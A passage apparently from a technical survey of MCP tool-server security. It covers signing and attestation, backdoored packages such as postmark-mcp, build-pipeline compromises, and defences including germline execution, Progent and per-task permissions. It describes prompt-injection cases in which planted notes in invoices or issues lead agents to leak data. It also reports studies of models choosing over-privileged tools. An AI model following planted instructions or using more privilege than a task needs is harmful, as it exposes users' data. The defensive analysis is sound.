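The bookkeeper can compute the hash of a program on disk, but not of one running on the publisher's machine. A publisher could release signed source code for its invoice server and run different code, leaving users with a valid signature for a program that doesn't process their invoices.

OX Security looked at 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, among them MCP servers, npm and PyPI packages and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports several percentages from the study, and they don't all have the same base:

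| OX Security's figure for MCP servers | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | Servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| 16% ran code at installation or import | Servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| 70% had a source owner whom OX could find | Unclear, either all servers or the flagged ones |
| 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls | Unclear, either all servers or the flagged ones |
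| 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed | Presumably the malicious servers |

The 22% is therefore not an estimate of how many MCP servers are poisoned. The 82% can't plausibly refer to all servers, because the great majority would then be malicious.

The 67% figure matters most for signing. OX says that no outsider can verify the deployed code of these servers. If 67% is a share of all servers in the study, about two thirds of them are beyond what package signing can cover. If it is a share of only the flagged servers, it is weak evidence about the servers most people use.

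If my reading of the last figure were wrong, ETDI and mcpseal would look better than they should.

 

Checks for changed definitions help only against servers that start out harmless. If 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious when OX first observed them, at most 18% turned malicious during the study. Some of the 82% may have turned malicious before the study began in July, so the true share of rug pulls could be higher.

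A web address is weak evidence of who runs a remote server. In its separate study of three public registries, OX found that more than 2% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, and a buyer could set up a new server at the old address and get a valid web certificate for it, because the certificate shows only control of the address. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) adds that some listed hosts ran through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet.

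### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a way for a host to check a remote server's identity before using it. The scheme is part of Enclawed, an agent program from Metere's company. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address, with its name, publisher, version and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The host refuses the server unless all of these conditions hold:

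- The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
- It has a signature and identifies the signing key.
- The key is on the host's own list of trusted keys, which nobody can change while the host is running.
- The key has not expired.
- The list allows this key to vouch for the stated level of sensitivity.
- The signature is valid.
- The level is high enough for the data involved.
- If the document lists web addresses, the server's address is one of them.

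The host also keeps an allowlist of tools for each server, so accepting a server doesn't mean accepting all its tools. If a mail server later adds a tool that deletes every message, the model can't call it until the operator puts it on the list. If a server fails the identity check, the stricter edition of Enclawed blocks the connection, while the open edition only issues a warning.

Metere reports that all 48 tests of the system passed. The host accepted two valid documents and rejected 12 invalid ones, and it refused 31 tool names designed to bypass the allowlist. A language model then generated 27,025 more tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all.

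The large numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The allowlist accepts only exact matches, and the test counted only names that weren't on it, so a correct program would refuse every one, however many were tried. The model also couldn't have produced a valid signature, because it had no signing key. These tests can't show how well the design copes with a stolen key or a dishonest publisher, but they can reveal programming errors. An earlier round found one that let a document for one address work at another.

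Metere also tried Enclawed with Google's live Gmail server. The host forwarded a permitted call and blocked one that wasn't on the allowlist. But Google doesn't publish the kind of signed document Enclawed requires, so the test used a locally signed configuration instead. The test is therefore evidence that the allowlist works, but not that the identity check does.

The scheme's signed document contains no hash of the server's code, so a publisher can replace the program without invalidating the signature. Metere acknowledges that the check applies at admission and that a separate monitor has to detect later changes in the tools.

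The other limit is that someone who buys an expired address could publish a saved copy of the old public document there. The document has no expiry date of its own, so the signature would still be valid and the address would still match. The host would therefore accept the new owner until the signing key expired or the operator removed it from the list. Metere lists expiry dates and revocation as future work. The host could also prevent this by asking the server to sign a fresh random number with the server's own private key, which the buyer wouldn't have.

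### What hardware attestation could add

Some processors can provide evidence of which program a remote machine started. They keep a program in a protected area of memory and hold a signing key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. For a remote invoice server, the check could work like this:

1. The publisher releases the server's code together with the hash that the processor should report for it.
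2. The processor computes the hash of the program as it loads.
3. The bookkeeper's host sends a random number $r$, so that the publisher can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the hash, the random number and the public key $p_c$ that the server uses for its encrypted connection.
5. The host verifies the signature through the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hash with the expected one and checks that the connection really uses $p_c$.

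With $s_h$ for the processor's key and $m$ for the program, the signed statement is:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(s_h, H(m, r, p_c)), \qquad \text{where } m \text{ enters as its own hash } H(m)$$

This would close the gap in Metere's scheme, because replacing the program would change the hash. The bookkeeper would still need someone to inspect the code behind the hash, and every legitimate update would need a new entry. The hash also covers only what the processor measures at the start. If the program downloads more code later, as the fake exchange servers did, the signed statement stays the same.

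Users would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have broken several such designs, in some cases with physical access to the machine. This weakness matters here because the publisher or its hosting company has that access.

### Messages

The NSA's guide to MCP advises signing the messages themselves, which serves a different purpose from signing code. The host would sign each call separately, and the signature should no longer be valid a minute later, whereas a publisher signs a release once and that signature remains useful for as long as people install the release.

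For `send_invoice`, the host could sign the tool's name, the arguments, the time and a random number. The server then checks that the signature is valid, that the time is recent and that it hasn't received this random number before. Without the last two checks, an attacker who recorded the call could resend it, and the server would accept it because the signature is still valid. The server can also sign its result together with the call's random number, so that nobody can attach an old result to a new call.

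Web encryption stops outsiders from altering messages in transit, but it protects each connection separately, and many firms route their calls through a gateway that decrypts and forwards them. Anyone who controls the gateway can alter a call, for example by changing the recipient of an invoice. If the host signed the call, the server would detect the change. Signing helps a local server much less, because it receives its messages directly from the host that started it.

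The July 2026 revision requires calls over the web to repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers, which gateways can read without opening the message. If the host signed only the body, an attacker at the gateway could change the headers and perhaps get the call past a rule meant to block it. The signature should therefore cover both the headers and the body, or the server should reject any call in which they differ.

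A signature also doesn't prevent a retry from repeating a call that already went through. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the revision requires the client to send the call again as a new request. The new request would have its own random number and a valid signature, so the server would accept it. If the first call had already sent the customer the invoice, the limit of one email per invoice per day would be needed to prevent a second email.

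Message signing also needs a different kind of key. A publisher can keep a code signing key offline and use it a few times a year. The host needs its message key for every call, so that key has to be on a running computer, where an intruder can use it to sign anything. A thief who has the message key can make calls as one host, while a stolen code signing key can put malicious code on every user's machine.

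A signature shows which host sent a call and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the bookkeeper wanted the call, because the host will also sign one triggered by a planted note.

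## What does a valid signature say about behaviour?

A release can do harm even if the key holder signed it, much as a signed call can. Critics and defenders of signing agree on this but disagree about how much a signature is worth given that limit.

Critics point to harmful releases that pass every check. After attackers took over a build process in May 2026, the security company StepSecurity said that provenance shows which pipeline built a package but not whether that pipeline was working as intended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

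Defenders of code signing reply that nobody promised a valid signature would guarantee how code behaves. GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* lists what verification covers, including the package's name and hash, the certificate behind the signature and the entry in the public log. None of these checks involves reading or running the code. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, concedes that a signed package isn't necessarily trustworthy. On this view, signatures are useful because they let people reject impostors, trace a bad release to its source and stop trusting that source.

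A user who installs a server under a familiar name can get harmful code in four ways. An impostor may have published it, somebody may have hijacked the publisher's account or build, the publisher may be dishonest, or honest code may have a serious flaw. If each of these is unlikely, the total risk is roughly their sum:

$$p \approx p_{\text{impostor}} + p_{\text{hijack}} + p_{\text{dishonest}} + p_{\text{flaw}}$$

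Checking the signer against the expected one can bring the impostor term close to zero. It does little to reduce the other three, though it may help people respond after something goes wrong. There seem to be no good estimates of these terms for tool servers, so the dispute has to be argued from individual cases.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other firms' software. In September 2025 it had an official MCP server on GitHub but none on npm. Somebody copied the official code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark says the impostor published 15 versions to build trust and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16.

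According to Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, it was a single line of code that blind-copied every email to the author's address. When a model used the server to send an email, the server passed it to Postmark with the extra recipient, and Postmark delivered both copies. The model received the usual confirmation.

The Hacker News reports that the package's clean versions lasted about two days, since its author uploaded it on 15 September and released the backdoored version on 17 September. Koi instead describes a tool that worked for months before it became malicious. Koi also reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organizations relies on a guess that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use. The package had such a short history that Postmark's name was probably a better reason to trust it.

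The table applies five controls to version 1.0.16. The results follow from how the added line worked, not from a test.

| Control | Would it have stopped the copies? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only packages from Postmark itself | Yes | Postmark had published no MCP server on npm, so this check would have refused the clean versions too |
| Accept only the same publisher as before | No | The same account published the clean versions and the backdoor |
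| File sandbox | No | The server already had each email's text and needed no extra files |
| Egress allowlist with only Postmark's address | No | The server sent the email to Postmark, and Postmark delivered the copy |
| Limit on recipients at the mail service | Yes, if it covers blind copies | The author's address was not on the list |

Pinning a publisher's key at the first installation doesn't protect the host if that publisher is an impostor. The host needs to know in advance which account or key belongs to Postmark, for example from Postmark's website.

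The recipient limit suits the bookkeeper's invoice server, which has a fixed customer list, but not a shop that has to email anyone who places an order. That shop could instead have its mail service reject all blind copies, although an attacker could then send the copy as a separate message.

Attribution added little protection in this case. Koi describes the developer as a software engineer who used his real name, and The Hacker News found 31 other packages under the same account. If the account was genuine, being easy to identify didn't deter him.

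Revocation could have helped more. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies already on users' machines kept working. A host that checked for revoked releases at every start could have refused to run them.

### Valid attestations on harmful packages

The thief in the Cline case had only a publishing token, so the harmful release lacked an attestation. In several 2026 attacks, attackers took control of the projects' build processes and obtained valid attestations.

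TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages. SLSA describes three weaknesses that made this possible:

1. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from strangers' proposed changes with the project's own privileges.
2. That code could alter a cache of stored files, which the release workflow later used.
3. Code from the altered cache could read the login token with which the release workflow identified itself to npm and Sigstore.

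The attackers used the token to publish the packages. The resulting attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and build service. A user who checked every field against the expected values would have accepted the packages.

This is a problem for some claims made for attestations. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* presents them as protection against a compromised build process. Stacklok's program ToolHive checks that an MCP server's image came from the expected source and workflow. That check would catch an image that somebody built elsewhere and pushed to the registry, but it would miss an attack like the one on TanStack.

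SLSA blames the build platform instead. At Build Level 2 of its standard, which npm's provenance meets, a hosted service builds the package and authenticates the statement about it. Level 3 also requires that one build can't influence another and that the code in a build can't reach the signing credentials. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the cache. StepSecurity and others had reported that the TanStack packages carried Level 3 attestations, which SLSA says is wrong. The defence is fair, but if security companies misjudge a build's level, we can hardly expect the bookkeeper to judge it correctly.

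Outside the attestations, SLSA also found that both workflow runs that published harmful packages ended with the status "failed". An alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check a run's status.

A better build platform wouldn't have helped in the case of `dforge-mcp`, a genuine MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September 2026, an attacker with access to the maintainer's account changed the project's source and release workflow. The project's normal build then published version 0.2.21 with a valid attestation, even though the release contained a program that let the attacker control the user's computer.

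The harmful version was the latest for just under 36 minutes, so pnpm's default one-day wait would have protected new users. npm's block on install scripts would not have protected them, because the harmful code ran only when somebody started the server. `npm audit signatures` would have accepted the release.

Sigstore's public log still has the attestation, which identifies the attacker's commit. This helps trace what happened, but it doesn't reveal who the attacker was. CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got into the account. Other researchers attribute a related campaign to North Korea, but CloudSEK's own check didn't confirm that.

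Red Hat had a similar incident a few months earlier. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in a code editor extension gave an attacker access to a GitHub account on 29 May. The attacker used the account to put harmful code into 32 npm packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, reports that the releases had valid attestations because Red Hat's real pipeline built them. Red Hat found no product that contained the harmful releases.

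SLSA proposes two further checks for such attacks. The first is for an independent party to rebuild a package from its public source and compare the results. This could have exposed the TanStack packages, where the source was clean but the build was not, provided that the build normally gives identical output each time. It would probably have missed the harmful code in `dforge-mcp`, because that code was in the source. The second check addresses harmful source code by requiring signed evidence that a change was reviewed and refusing releases without it, but a tool server with a single maintainer has nobody to do the review.

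Even the check for the expected repository can fail. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw, found by Bloom Security, in which npm identified a maintainer's repository by its name alone. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, publish new versions of the package and get valid attestations for them. Bloom demonstrated this on its own package. It is unknown whether anybody exploited the flaw.

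A user who expected the repository's new name would have noticed the mismatch, but a user whose rule still had the old name would not, because the attacker's repository had that name. GitHub gives each repository a permanent numeric ID, so a rule that compares IDs is safer. Since October, npm has tied each publishing configuration to the repository's permanent identity the first time the configuration is used to publish successfully. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this applies to configurations that had already been used to publish.

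In November, attackers put credential-stealing code into two releases of Microsoft's official `agent-framework` package for Python. Users were installing the package they meant to install, whether or not these releases had attestations. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1, but this wasn't enough because the attackers could still publish, and they uploaded 1.26.2.

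An egress allowlist would probably have worked better here than against `postmark-mcp`, because the stolen credentials went to a public web service that an application built with Microsoft's framework would rarely need to contact. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends blocking unapproved destinations and using credentials that expire within an hour, to limit what a harmful package can steal and where it can send the data.

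### A permitted destination can receive the wrong data

An allowlist restricts where a program sends data but not which data it sends. Suppose a firm's document server uses an outside service to turn scanned pages into text. The firm lets this service see invoices but not salaries. A manager asks the model to summarize a salary sheet, and the document server reads it. Later, the bookkeeper has an invoice scanned. If the server kept the salary sheet in memory, hidden code in the server can add it to the request that sends the invoice. The allowlist permits this request because it includes the service, and the publisher's signature is still valid.

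The same thing can happen within one call. If the model gives the server both an invoice and a salary sheet, and only the invoice should go to the outside service, an ordinary sandbox won't stop the server from sending the salary sheet too.

To study these two problems, Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code for five kinds of tool server in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. All of them passed the signature check and did their advertised job. Inspecting the releases beforehand also missed many of them. After the researchers disguised the hidden code, a code scan flagged only one of the 52. A trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but missed releases whose hidden code waits for a later call or a particular document.

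MCPGuard-Dynamic didn't stop leaks through a permitted destination either. Aun and colleagues don't call this a bug, since the sandbox is meant only to control which destinations a tool can reach.

### Germline execution

Their alternative controls which data the code has when it contacts each destination, instead of judging the code. The name comes from biology, where changes a body acquires during its life don't pass into the cells that the next generation grows from.

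The administrator gives every document a set of labels $\ell(x)$, such as "finance" or "hr", and every destination a set of labels $c(d)$ that it may see. For a call with documents $X$, the documents that destination $d$ may see are:

$$V(d) = \{x \in X : \ell(x) \subseteq c(d)\}$$

If the scanning service may see only "finance", then $V(d)$ contains the invoice but not the salary sheet. A call that involves both documents runs like this:

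1. When the firm installs the server, the host checks its signature and starts it in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the code but never receives any user data.
2. When the call arrives, a planner groups the destinations and the recipients of the answer by what each may see. It reads only the labels, not the documents. Here the scanning service forms one group and the model, which may see both documents, forms another.
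3. A trusted program called the broker checks that the germline is still free of user data, then makes a fresh copy of it for the scanning service. This copy gets the invoice. It also gets the name of the salary sheet, but with empty contents.
4. The broker sends this copy's request to the scanning service and records the reply.
5. The broker makes another copy for the model, with both documents. This copy may also try to contact the scanning service, but the broker never delivers its requests. If a request is identical to the earlier one, the copy gets the recorded reply. If it differs, the broker logs the difference and returns a placeholder.
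6. The copy for the model returns its answer. The broker has discarded each copy as soon as it finished, so the server can't keep either document in memory for the next call.

Some legitimate tools need to keep information between calls, such as a login. The broker stores this information outside the copies and keeps it separate for each set of permitted labels.

Aun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, whatever a destination receives can depend only on information it may see. With $m$ for the public details of the call, $s$ for the stored information available to the destination's copy, $t$ for a fixed clock and random seed, and $r$ for the replies that copy may receive:

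$$\text{requests to } d = F(m, V(d), s, t, r)$$

$F$ stands for the server's code, and the proof holds for any code, including malicious code. Hidden code can still run, but it can't add the salary sheet because it doesn't have access to it.

The planner has to create a copy for every destination the server declares, even those the call might not use. Suppose it made a copy for the scanning service only when the copy with both documents tried to contact that service. Hidden code could then contact the service or not, depending on a secret in the salary sheet, and the service would learn one bit per call. In a test over 64 calls, this revealed a complete 64-bit secret, but nothing was revealed when the planner made copies for every declared destination.

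### How well it worked

The researchers combined their harmful releases into 51 attack cases and ran each three times, for 153 runs per defence. They counted a leak whenever a marker string from a protected document reached a destination that wasn't allowed to receive it.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| As above, with labels on tool replies | 108 | 70.6% |
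| As above, with a sandbox and egress allowlist | 51 | 33.3% |
| As above, with a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy per call | 9 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0 | 0% |

The 5.9% comes from the researchers' own system with the separate copies for each destination removed, so the best result among the other defences is 9.8%. Starting a fresh process for every call stopped 36 of the 51 leaks that the sandbox had let through, because much of the hidden code needed to keep information between calls.

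These percentages depend on which attacks the researchers chose to write, so they don't estimate how often real servers would leak. The detector also recognized only certain ways of encoding the marker strings. The proof is a better reason than the 153 runs to expect germline execution to stop such leaks, since a copy can't send data in any encoding if it never received that data.

The delay is small compared with the time a language model takes. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. Copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds and was barely faster than a fresh process. In a normal session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. The researchers also made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code, and the output was the same as without the defence,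 apart from the time of day reported by a clock tool.

Germline execution can also produce evidence against a particular signed release. If the two copies send different requests, the broker can rerun the release to test whether the salary sheet caused the difference. The record includes the release's hash, so others can repeat the test, and a host could use the result as grounds for revocation. This partly supports the defenders' point about attribution, but the broker logged a difference in only 12 of the 153 attack runs, because hidden code with nothing to leak usually behaves like honest code.

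### What germline execution assumes and leaves out

The proof assumes that the operating system kernel, the broker, the signature check and the labels are correct. If the administrator labels the salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the scanning service may receive it. File names and call arguments count as public, so a file called "Okafor dismissal" would reveal sensitive information through its name.

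Aun and colleagues exclude leaks through timing, where a program encodes data in how long it waits. Running the copies one at a time reduced one such channel from about 40 bits per second to at most 0.61, but didn't close it. They also leave heavy simultaneous use for future work. Their prototype runs Python servers on Linux.

Remote servers are harder to handle because the host can't copy them. The broker has to treat any reply from a remote server as possibly containing everything the server was ever allowed to read. In one test, this rule stopped a leak that ordinary labels missed, but it also blocked three public posts by an honest server, while ordinary labels blocked one.

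The guarantee covers only the disclosure of data, so a server could still delete files or send a customer a false bank account number. The guarantee probably wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp` either. Postmark has to see each email in order to deliver it, and the prototype identifies a destination by its host name, so a request with an extra recipient would still go to a destination that is allowed to see the data. For the same reason, germline execution would add little to the bookkeeper's invoice server, which handles one kind of document and contacts one mail service. It is more useful for a server that sends documents of different sensitivity to different places.

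### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, also label data by who may see it, but they apply the labels in the agent program rather than in the tool server. When a tool returns a result, the system labels it based mainly on the tool and the call's inputs. If the model then tries to pass the result to someone who isn't allowed to see it, the system blocks the call.

Data labels defend against prompt injection. If an attacker plants a note telling the model to email the salary sheet to a stranger, the label on the sheet blocks the email even if the model tries to send it. Germline execution leaves prompt injection to CaMeL and FIDES.

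The labels that CaMeL and FIDES assign to data can be wrong if a tool keeps data from earlier calls. Aun and colleagues tested this in CaMeL's published code with a tool that received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. CaMeL labelled the second result as public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the original email there. The test required the administrator to have declared the tool free of side effects, which a dishonest publisher would encourage. The researchers had no code for FIDES, so they based their criticism of it on its published description.

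In the table above, labels prevented only 6 of 114 leaks. That doesn't fairly measure how well they work against prompt injection, because these attacks were in the tools' own code. The two approaches can also work together, since germline execution includes stored information when it labels a result, and CaMeL or FIDES could then use that label to decide where the result may go.

### Genuine code that is no longer safe

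A server can also be dangerous when its authors mean no harm. A publisher check would confirm that the abandoned reference servers in Glow Labs' study came from Anthropic, but they have serious flaws that nobody will fix.

Glow Labs examined sessions in which a coding assistant installed or suggested one of these abandoned servers. According to Help Net Security, the assistant seems to have taken the package's name from the model's training data in 98% of these sessions, and the user had asked for it by name in the other 2%. This suggests that users rarely chose these packages themselves. The study left out sessions without an abandoned server, so the 98% is not the rate at which assistants choose one. The pattern appeared in several assistants and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

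In one example, a user wanted a server for GitHub, and the assistant picked Anthropic's abandoned one instead of the one GitHub maintains. A host that accepted only GitHub's signature for a GitHub server would have refused Anthropic's server. The check that would have stopped `postmark-mcp` could therefore also help when the publisher, like Anthropic, isn't an impostor, but it works only for services that offer their own server.

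Revocation is the obvious remedy for the rest, but someone has to carry it out. npm lets an owner remove a package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The abandoned GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. npm removes malware itself, but Glow's researcher found no case of it removing a package for a vulnerability. The maintainers said they would consider deprecating the package, which displays a warning but doesn't prevent installation.

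Glow Labs has not yet seen attacks that use these flaws. Until somebody fixes or withdraws the servers, a sandbox can limit the damage. For the flaw in the browser server, a sandbox that allows only the browser to start would block most of what an attacker could do.

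## Can the minimum permissions be known in advance?

A sandbox rule such as "start only the browser" works because somebody knew beforehand what the server would need. People disagree about how often that is possible.

Those who favour a fixed list of permissions point out that it exists before anybody uses the server, so a reviewer can compare it with the code, a tester can run the server under it, and the publisher can sign it with the release. AgentBound's manifests are lists of this kind. Every user gets the same list, so if one finds that it is too broad, the others benefit.

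Critics reply that a fixed list of permissions suits a program with one job, but a general-purpose agent gets tasks that nobody listed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one older kind of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues of one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. A fixed list is therefore either too wide for most tasks or too narrow for some.

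### One customer on most days, 400 at year end

Suppose the firm with the invoice server has 400 customers. On an ordinary day the bookkeeper emails an invoice to one of them, and at the end of the year to all 400. A fixed grant has to cover the busiest day, so it lets the server read and send all 400 customers' invoices every day. A per-task grant covers only the customers in the bookkeeper's request.

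If a customer counts as exposed whenever a hijacked model could read or send that customer's invoices, the two compare like this:

| | Exposed under a fixed grant | Exposed under a grant per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 400 | 1 |
| Year end | 400 | 400 |

Over a year with 249 ordinary working days and one year-end day, the fixed grant creates 100,000 customer-days of exposure and the per-task grant creates 649. Exposure on the year-end day is the same under both, so an attacker whose planted note is read that day does as much damage under either grant.

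An administrator could also write the exception into a fixed list that allows one customer a day, except in the last week of December. This works because invoicing is predictable, but it would fail if the firm changed its bank in May and had to send every customer a corrected invoice.

Ordinary access tokens can't limit permissions to a single task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes, however fine, attach to a kind of operation, such as sending mail, while a task requires an operation with particular arguments, such as sending Okafor Ltd its September invoice. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. Its developers report that it allowed every harmless task in their tests and blocked every adversarial call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain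 requests the user didn't intend.

So a grant per task is smaller, but somebody has to work out what each task needs while the user waits.

### Permissions as a cost that the agent weighs

Parkinson and colleagues want the agent itself to take part in this. They would show the planner (the component that chooses the agent's actions, typically a language model) what each permission costs. They call the idea elastic least privilege, and it works like this:

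1. The owner gives the agent a small baseline of permissions, plus an outer limit called the envelope.
2. For each tool, the planner sees how much the extra permission would cost per minute. In the suggested scale, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.
3. A separate program, the issuer, grants extra permissions as leases that expire. The planner can return one early to stop the charge.
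4. The charges come out of a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.
5. Repeated requests raise the price. If the budget can't cover a request within the envelope, the owner has to decide.

The price also rises as a session approaches the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something. With $k$ of these three present, the multiplier is $s = 1/(1 - k/3)$, which gives 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The issuer refuses the third at any price. With $w_g$ for the weight of each extra permission $g$ and $h_g \ge 1$ for the surcharge on repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

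$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

Suppose, for example, that an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline already includes issues written by strangers, so reading the code scores 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together score 12, because writing to a public repository adds a way to send information out. A planner that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions totals 93 units, including a small penalty. If it had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 240, and it would have held write access more than three times as long.

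In another example, a planted issue gets the model to request one private repository after another. It obtains eight, but its remaining budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer prevents the leak by refusing to let a session with both untrusted text and private data write to a public repository. The budget only limits how much the hijacked model can collect. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure and not harm, since a disclosure can happen in seconds. The issuer's rule also blocks honest work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

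Parkinson and colleagues didn't test the scheme on an agent. Their examples come from a short simulation with numbers they chose to make the model's behaviour visible. They leave open whether planners would respond to the prices at all, because a language model doesn't inherently try to save its budget.

### How often models choose a stronger tool than they need

The proposal cites a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. Three had ordinary permissions and three had broader ones, but any of the six could do the job alone. In one scenario, the task is to record an employee's new manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system with its usual checks, while a more privileged one writes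 directly to the database.

Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which an ordinary tool couldn't do the job or the difference in privilege was unclear.

Each model had up to five turns. The researchers made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a stronger tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

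Those errors explain much of the result. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The 30% figure therefore describes agents whose tools keep failing, and applying it to ordinary use would be a mistake.

A follow-up by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, supports this reading. It removed the errors for three small models. With the errors, two Qwen models had turned to a stronger tool too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios. Without them, they used one in 8.1% and 6.1%. The rate for the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, was 12.9% either way.

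The follow-up also tested whether visible costs change what planners do. The researchers added a short note to every tool description, such as "write, cost 3/10", and ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Some runs had an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The notes had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
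|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the early use of stronger tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model typically tried each ordinary tool once and then used a stronger one, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. With both the notes and the instruction, the share of tasks the model finished by any means fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

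Notes about response times, which the researchers added as a control, didn't reduce early use in any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with the combination. Claude rarely used a stronger tool under any condition, but without help it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

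This partly supports elastic least privilege. Planners respond to visible costs, but these costs were fixed labels without a budget, so the proposal's enforcement remains untested. In the best condition, Qwen3.5-397B still used an unnecessary stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios, which is too often to rely on the model's choice without an external limit. Someone other than the server's publisher also has to assign the labels, because the publisher could label a dangerous tool as low-cost.

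### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets such a limit for each task. A language model writes the policy as a set of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code then enforces the policy by blocking any call that no rule allows.

Suppose the invoice server also has a tool that finds a customer's invoice numbers, and the bookkeeper asks the agent to send Okafor Ltd its September invoice. A run could look like this:

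1. The policy model reads the bookkeeper's request and the tool definitions. It allows a search for Okafor's invoices, and allows the agent to read and send invoices by number.
2. The search returns number 1047. The policy model proposes to limit reading and sending to 1047. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
3. The agent reads the invoice, which contains a planted note asking it to send out every invoice in the folder. If the note fools the policy model, it proposes to allow all numbers again. This adds permissions, so Progent asks for approval.

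With $A(P)$ for all the calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if:

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this for every possible argument, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink until somebody approves an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second collection, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that agents completed about as many tasks as before, with at most a marginal reduction when there was no attack. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

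These tests used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. A better model leaves fewer attacks for Progent to block, but the relative reduction was still more than 90%.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets permissions without relying on a language model to write the policy. It starts from the scopes that services such as mail providers already define, and works out which scopes include others. It then looks for the least permissive set that covers the calls a task requires, and the user approves the result. A later call outside that set would need another approval.

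In general form, this is a covering problem. With $x_j = 1$ if the user grants scope $j$ and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ for the cost of that scope, and $S_i$ for the scopes that permit call $i$:

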